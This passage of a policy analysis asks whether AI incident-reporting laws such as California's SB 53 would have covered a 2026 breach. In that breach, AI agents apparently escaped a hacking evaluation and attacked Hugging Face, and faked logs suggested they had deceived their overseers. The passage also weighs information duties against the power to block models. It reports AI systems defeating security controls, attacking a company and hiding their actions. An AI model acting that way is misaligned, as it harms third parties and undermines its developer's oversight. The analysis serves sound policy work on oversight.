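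Journalists, lawyers and an Anthropic co-founder have given three explanations: the law requires serious harm, it excludes evaluations, and the models fell below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The law's wording is the best guide to which is right. The law recognises four kinds of incident, and New York and Illinois define incidents the same way.

| Kind of incident | Conditions | Did the breach qualify? |
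|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | "Materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to produce the deception | Uncertain |

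The harm requirement therefore rules out every category except deception. It is also the only reason the breach did not count as a loss of control, a term that otherwise fairly describes what happened.

The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion probably did not apply. That evaluation, ExploitGym, tests hacking skill, and as Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI did not design it to make models deceive the company or attack a real business.

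When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's finding about the faked logs, published in late August, makes deception more plausible. The incident must also have materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody, did limited financial damage and fell far short of mass casualties. Someone could argue that models able to break out of a test and attack a company do increase that risk. But Snow gave the state's view before METR published, which illustrates a second circularity. A developer can't tell whether it has to report an incident until it knows whether the incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, and often only an investigation can establish that.

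The compute-based explanation comes from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who does not know how much compute OpenAI uses. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that SB 53 covers a developer once it has begun training a single model at 10^26 FLOP, so OpenAI could be subject to the law because of another model. But each category of incident concerns a "frontier model". At least one of the two models in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and the research prototype, would therefore also have had to exceed that threshold for the breach to count as an incident under the law. OpenAI has not said whether either did.

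Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the threshold for reporting an incident. If she meant training compute, her remark conflicts with Maldonado's account that Grok 3 had passed 10^26 seven months earlier.

The state's comments fit the harm requirement better than the compute line. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which concerns the kind of incident, not the size of the model. The harm requirement is also the only explanation that holds whatever OpenAI's compute figures turn out to be, although the deception category leaves some room for dispute.

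California then reviewed the law. Newsom's September order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cited AI agents that had defeated security measures. A state agency published its recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting and independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These changes would address the harm requirement and the lack of outside scrutiny before release. The agency also recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, which could cover models below 10^26, depending on how legislators write them.

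### What the case supports

Defenders of the frontier-novelty rationale can point out that a definition based on deaths and large losses missed an unfamiliar event at a leading developer. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature finds that timely reports help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. A definition that mostly covers events in which someone has already been hurt is too late for that purpose. The prototype was also more capable than anything OpenAI had released, and under this rationale regulators should look at such models.

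People who want to regulate only demonstrated hazards can reply that ordinary security work at Hugging Face uncovered the attack without any compute trigger. They can add that hacking was a known danger, and that legislators could fix the law by removing the harm requirement for loss of control. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act requires no harm for three of its four kinds of incident, including loss of control, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The attack would probably have qualified as an incident under the bill if the models were above its training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

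If McCandlish is right, the breach gives critics of compute thresholds their strongest argument, because a better definition of an incident would not help if the law did not cover the model. Without OpenAI's figures, though, the breach is much better evidence against SB 53's definition of an incident than against its compute threshold.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach because it gave the state several ways to act. The bill's text partly supports him. It defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", with possible causes including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Both causes fit the breach well, and neither requires anyone to have been hurt. Developers would have had 72 hours to report such an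 incident to the attorney general.

The claim is less certain than it sounds, for two reasons. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, which SB 1047 defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. The bill also set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, on top of its minimum training cost. If the compute threshold kept the models out of SB 53, it would ordinarily have kept them out of SB 1047 too.

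SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which did not depend on an incident. In the California Legislature's version, the audits would have begun in January 2026, and the attorney general could have seen the full audit report on request. An audit might have found the weak controls, but the first one would not have had to be finished by July. SB 1047 would probably have made a report more likely than SB 53 did, which is a weaker claim than Wiener's.

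### Duties that could find an unfamiliar danger

Outside experts are more likely to find something unexpected if they can choose what to look for. A law could give them access to a model before release and during internal use, with time to explore beyond a fixed list of tests. The limits OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood suggest that this access should not depend entirely on the developer's permission. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends independent investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another.

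Monitoring internal use would cover the period when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused most of these incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports on unreleased models, so that a company does not rush its assessment just before a launch. For most incidents, they would allow a short notice first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company is not punished for looking harder for faults.

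A broad reporting duty has to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a definition that includes them and lists the discovery of novel risks among the uses of incident reports. GovAI would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena propose a more general test based on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Under that test, an unexpected event could be reportable even if it did not fit an existing category.

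Legislators tend to write definitions around the last incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed definition, which covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face breach, but it would not cover the visa applications, because the model submitted those through a public website without bypassing any controls.

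If incidents are defined broadly, developers may send in thousands of trivial reports and bury the important ones. In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, Ziosi and co-authors name the sorting of incident reports as one of the choices that will shape how California manages risk. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the reporting categories so that developers could stop reporting events that everyone already understands.

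*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still largely decide what to report. In October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that it then put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies published voluntary practices the next day. Australia went further on 10 November, when its prime minister announced plans for mandatory rapid reporting and independent evaluations throughout development, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed incident reporting, access to models and controls on internal use among the gaps in Britain's rules.

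Some incident reporting can work without a trigger set in advance. A law could require victims of attacks by AI agents, such as Hugging Face, to report the attacks whatever the size of the model responsible. But a victim may not know whose model attacked it. OpenAI could identify its own models because it had records of what they had done. GovAI therefore recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. Developers have to start keeping such records before anything goes wrong, so the law has to specify in advance which developers must keep them.

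A threshold for these duties would still leave out smaller models that anyone can download. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. Researchers there showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another, and that the worm adapted its strategy as it spread. The owner of an infected computer could report such an attack, but the developer of the model would have no record of it.

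## How much can a government ask for before a hazard is shown?

A developer has to keep records and admit outside testers before anyone knows whether its model is dangerous. Most of these models will probably turn out to be harmless. A legislature therefore needs a reason to impose these requirements on a company that has hurt nobody and, as far as anyone can tell, is not about to hurt anyone.

A government can justify asking for information before a hazard is shown partly because the people at risk cannot get it themselves. A developer can study an unreleased model and outsiders cannot, yet much of the damage from a dangerous ability would fall on outsiders, who never agreed to the risk. They therefore have a fair claim to know what the developer knows, but a weaker claim to stop the model, because they might also benefit from it.

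### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, by a panel of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. In the passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote, the panel warns that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if capabilities advance suddenly while governments wait for stronger evidence, the panel warns, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

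In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, Ziosi and co-authors add that premature rules can become entrenched even if they do not work. They see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write later laws.

Information duties work only if they produce useful evidence. SB 53's definition of an incident was so narrow that, in the state's view, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. Legislators can draft an information duty badly, and it can become entrenched like any other rule. But a badly drafted duty usually does less harm than holding back a harmless model.

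The panel also separated risks with established evidence of harm, such as scams and sexual images made without consent, from risks whose evidence was still growing. The second group included AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others expected societal-scale harm within a few years or even months. By November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors were describing some once-hypothetical risks as serious and documented.

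Governments cannot count on getting evidence of a hazard before anyone is hurt. People who preferred to wait can point out that the Hugging Face breach provided this evidence without injuring anyone, but the first clear evidence that a model can help someone spread a pathogen might be an outbreak.

### What counts as evidence

Representative Lofgren wanted any framework for AI risk to rest on empirical data. Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to follow evidence, but they count scientific theory, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries as evidence, along with records of past harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode.

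That example supports rules about known hazards better than a search for unknown ones. Physicists could predict what a nuclear weapon would do because they had a theory of how it worked, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what a larger AI model will do. Bommasani and colleagues also cite seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation as rules that supported both innovation and public trust. They say rules like these can do good when aimed at harms that scientists have validated or widely hypothesised. In each case, people could describe the harm before they wrote the rule.

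Bommasani and colleagues also advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which nobody can calculate for an unidentified hazard. To address this gap, they propose policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful events.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make a sharper version of this argument, that a high standard of evidence can prevent anyone from producing the evidence. Developers control access to their models and largely decide which risks to study. If a government acts only on strong evidence, a developer that never looks for a danger may never face a rule about it, and the lack of evidence becomes an argument for leaving things as they are. Casper and co-authors compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where calls for more evidence helped to delay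 regulation. They conclude that regulators should begin by making it easier to find and study AI's risks.

Bommasani and colleagues draw on the same two industries. They describe how suppressing independent research on tobacco limited consumers' choices, and how energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally. But they do not assume AI companies have the same motives, and note that many have called for transparency.

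Both groups therefore support information duties before anyone has shown a hazard. Their argument does not automatically justify restrictive duties, because withholding a model may produce no evidence. The argument also gives legislators a way to judge an information duty later. If regulators have learned nothing new from several years of reports and outside tests, the main justification for the duty has failed, even if no catastrophe has occurred.

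### The precautionary principle

The frontier-novelty rationale resembles the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious threat before science has confirmed it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong form of this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a regulator must avoid any decision that might cause serious harm. It cannot allow the release of a model that might help an attacker, but it also cannot delay the model, because the delay might hold back a new medicine or leave defenders without a tool for finding software flaws. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on some dangers and overlook others.

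This objection is especially strong for unknown dangers, since a new model's benefits may be as hard to foresee as its risks.

The best reply is to limit when the principle applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrowed three conditions from John Rawls under which it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The conditions are that decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, that they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options could end in an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks.

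For frontier models, the condition about probabilities clearly holds, and an unacceptable outcome is at least realistic. Whether the condition about gains holds depends on the duty. Society gives up very little if developers only have to test and report, since it still gets the model. But if they have to withhold the model for a year, people may lose treatments and tools they care about a great deal. So even the narrower principle supports information duties more readily than long delays.

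### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much the cost of a duty matters. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a new model has a probability p of containing a hidden hazard that would cause $10 billion in damage. An information duty leads someone to find the hazard 30 percent of the time, and half of these discoveries prevent the harm. The expected benefit for each model is:

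expected benefit = p × 0.30 × 0.50 × $10 billion = p × $1.5 billion

If the duty costs $5 million per model, it pays for itself when p is above about 0.33 percent, or one model in 300. A delay that costs $300 million and prevents the harm just as often pays for itself only if p is above 20 percent, or one model in five.

A delay might work better than a report because testers would have more time. If it prevented the harm in 60 percent of cases instead of 15 percent, it would be worth imposing when p was above 5 percent. That threshold is still 15 times the one for the information duty.

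The calculation assumes that half of the discoveries prevent the harm. A report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, for example when the developer repairs the model or the government blocks its release. If only a tenth of discoveries prevented the harm, the information duty would need a probability of 1.7 percent. The duty's value therefore depends partly on what the government may do after someone finds a danger.

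The number of models covered matters too. Suppose a compute threshold covers the 15 most advanced models each year, and each has a 1 percent chance of a hidden hazard. The legislature then lowers the threshold and covers ten times as many. If the other 135 models were equally likely to be hazardous, the benefits and costs would both rise tenfold, and the duty would be just as worthwhile. But most of them would be behind the frontier. If their chance of a new hazard is only 0.1 percent, the result changes:

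| Models covered | Chance of a hidden hazard in each | Expected benefit | Cost of the duty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 most advanced | 1% | $225 million | $75 million | +$150 million |
| 135 others | 0.1% | $203 million | $675 million | −$473 million |
| All 150 | 0.19% on average | $428 million | $750 million | −$323 million |

Examining the larger group could also make the search less effective. If an agency with the same staff had to examine 150 models and found 10 percent of hazards instead of 30 percent, the probability of a hazard would have to be 1 percent for the duty to break even. Even the leading models would only just reach that probability.

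A legislature could instead ask less of developers of ordinary models. Suppose a short notice costs $10,000 and leads to the discovery of only 1 percent of hazards, half of them in time. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost when p is above 0.02 percent, so it would be worthwhile for the 135 other models even though the full duty is not. This supports requiring developers to report the training compute of many models but to submit only a few for detailed testing.

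### Why nobody can estimate the probability

These results depend on p, and regulators can learn very little about p from past experience. Suppose they examine 15 models in a year and find nothing. Because examinations under the duty find only 30 percent of hazards, the chance of this result is (1 − 0.3p)^15. Even if 60 percent of the models contained a hazard, regulators would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none. At 95 percent confidence, a clean year therefore rules out only values of p above about 60 percent. To rule out values above 0.33 percent, regulators would need about 3,000 clean results, which would take 200 years at 15 models a year.

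Those models would also have to be alike, whereas the frontier-novelty rationale assumes that each generation differs from the last.

The probability also depends on what developers and governments do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training, testing and regulation can make the risks very small. If he is right, an estimate of p made under weak rules would not hold under strict ones. The calculation would also leave out one benefit of an information duty, since developers who expect outside scrutiny may build safer models.

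Legislators can still judge whether p is likely to be high enough to justify a duty's cost. The $5 million duty is justified if about one model in 300 has a serious hidden hazard. The surprises of 2026 make that figure plausible, although none of the incidents came close to causing $10 billion in damage. The $300 million delay requires a figure of about one model in five, which is much harder to defend. Legislators can therefore support the $5 million duty without a precise estimate of p, but they need much greater confidence that models are dangerous to support the delay. On this evidence, the frontier-novelty rationale supports information duties far more easily than restrictive ones.

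### When the loss would be permanent

The strongest argument against that conclusion is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government can weigh costs and benefits for ordinary workplace and chemical dangers, but that frontier AI could cause a permanent loss of human control over the future. A society that delays a harmless model, by contrast, can still release it later.

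The calculation changes dramatically if the possible loss is $10 trillion instead of $10 billion:

| Measure | Cost per model | Share of harms prevented | Probability needed for a $10 billion loss | Probability needed for a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information duty | $5 million | 15% | 0.33% | 0.00033% |
| Delay with the same effect | $300 million | 15% | 20% | 0.02% |
| More effective delay | $300 million | 60% | 5% | 0.005% |

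The information duty is still justified at a much lower probability than either delay. But anyone who thinks a model has even a 1 percent chance of causing the larger loss should support the delay too, since its expected benefit is 50 times its cost. For losses this large, comparing costs and benefits does not rule out restricting a model before a hazard is shown.

However, this argument would justify too much. If each model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the argument would justify spending up to $15 billion per model on a measure that prevented only 15 percent of such losses. Regulators would also need thousands of clean results to lower their estimate of p substantially, so almost no evidence could show that the restriction had become unnecessary.

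Sunstein's objection is also stronger here, because a delay could itself lead to a permanent loss. A less careful developer might take the lead while a careful one waited. If p is 1 percent and a delay prevents 15 percent of catastrophes, the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. It would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an equally bad outcome in some other way by more than that. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely.

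Delaying a model because of an unknown hazard helps only if somebody uses the time to look for the danger or prepare for it. A general delay for every model above a compute threshold is therefore hard to justify, but there is still a good case for quickly stopping a particular model once there is some evidence that it is dangerous.

That evidence can come from an information duty. Suppose p is 1 percent, and a test raises an alarm for 30 percent of hazardous models and 1 percent of harmless ones. Once a model has set off the alarm, the chance that it is hazardous is:

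(0.01 × 0.30) ÷ (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 23%

If blocking the model at that stage would prevent the harm half the time, a $300 million delay is worth its cost when the chance of the harm is above 6 percent, even for the smaller loss of $10 billion. The alarm is not proof that the model is dangerous, since three out of four such alarms would be false, but it gives the government evidence beyond the model's size. The government should need less evidence to act when the possible loss is higher.

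### The blocking standard in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress that was meant to settle how much evidence should be enough. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework from June.

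That framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The leaked draft used the same compute threshold, according to 24/7 Wall St. Training compute would thus help decide which companies had to admit evaluators, but the government would need other grounds to block a model.

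Those grounds were narrow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The June framework had used a looser standard, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

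The draft therefore largely follows the division between information duties and restrictive duties. A developer would have to accept scrutiny before anyone had shown a hazard, but the government could restrict a model only for three specified kinds of severe harm. If compute-based coverage helped evaluators find an unfamiliar danger that was equally severe but of a different kind, the government could not use this power to stop it.

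The procedure for blocking a model was also demanding. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. By contrast, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards.

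Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm when deciding whether the risk was severe and imminent, but listing only the drawbacks of blocking the model would encourage judges to give them extra weight in a close case.

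Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks, and he argued that this might make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law. He praised its provisions on company security and its ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research.

Other critics doubted that the evaluators would find much, because evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by developers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, the 30 percent discovery rate in the illustrative calculation is far too high, and the information duty would lose much of its value.

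Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a federal law that overrides state safety laws must at least be able to change. The draft never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, which is the entrenchment Ziosi and co-authors warn about. Anthropic had recognised part of the problem in June, when, according to The Decoder, it proposed reviewing the coverage criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with a measure of capability.

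Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court procedure in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the proposal with emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers. He promised to revise the draft's language on state laws and was willing to reconsider the damage and injury thresholds, which came from California law.

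Mowshowitz replied that Cimino's own comparison to workplace safety law supports faster action, since that law lets the government ask a court for a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the company. He wants the government to have a formal power to block a model immediately, followed by a quick challenge in court. He says the government already does this in practice, citing Anthropic's model Fable 5, and that its improvised use of the power damaged relations with allies.

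A short provisional order, such as the 45-day orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, would address much of both concerns. The government could act before a court had resolved every dispute about the evidence, and an expiry date would limit the harm from a mistaken or abusive order. A government could still abuse the power by threatening a company with repeated orders, so a court would need to review each one promptly.

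### Amodei's later proposals

On 30 November, about six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The other two principles would limit how far AI can speed up its own development and how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

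Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its internal training and use, if the model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". That standard is broader than the October draft's, which covered only three causes of harm. It could apply to a danger nobody had named. It is also vaguer, and Amodei wanted a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

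Amodei's proposed speed limits go further than information duties because they would restrict developers before there is evidence that a particular model is dangerous. They mainly target full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own abilities without human involvement. People have named this danger, but nobody has demonstrated it. His case for acting early is therefore closer to the argument from permanent loss than to the frontier-novelty rationale.

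The cost of a limit depends on its form. One option is to make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Such a rule need not delay the model's release to customers, so it could cost much less than the $300 million delay in the illustrative calculation. A limit on progress across the whole industry could cost far more.

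Anthropic has also postponed the training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. This shows that a leading developer can consider a restriction worthwhile before anyone has shown a hazard. It is weaker evidence for making the delay compulsory, since Anthropic chose the timing itself and could change its mind.

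Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might take the lead. He argues that legislation is necessary because one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public. But an industry-wide limit on progress could also protect Anthropic's position near the front, so legislators have reason to seek independent advice on how to design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.
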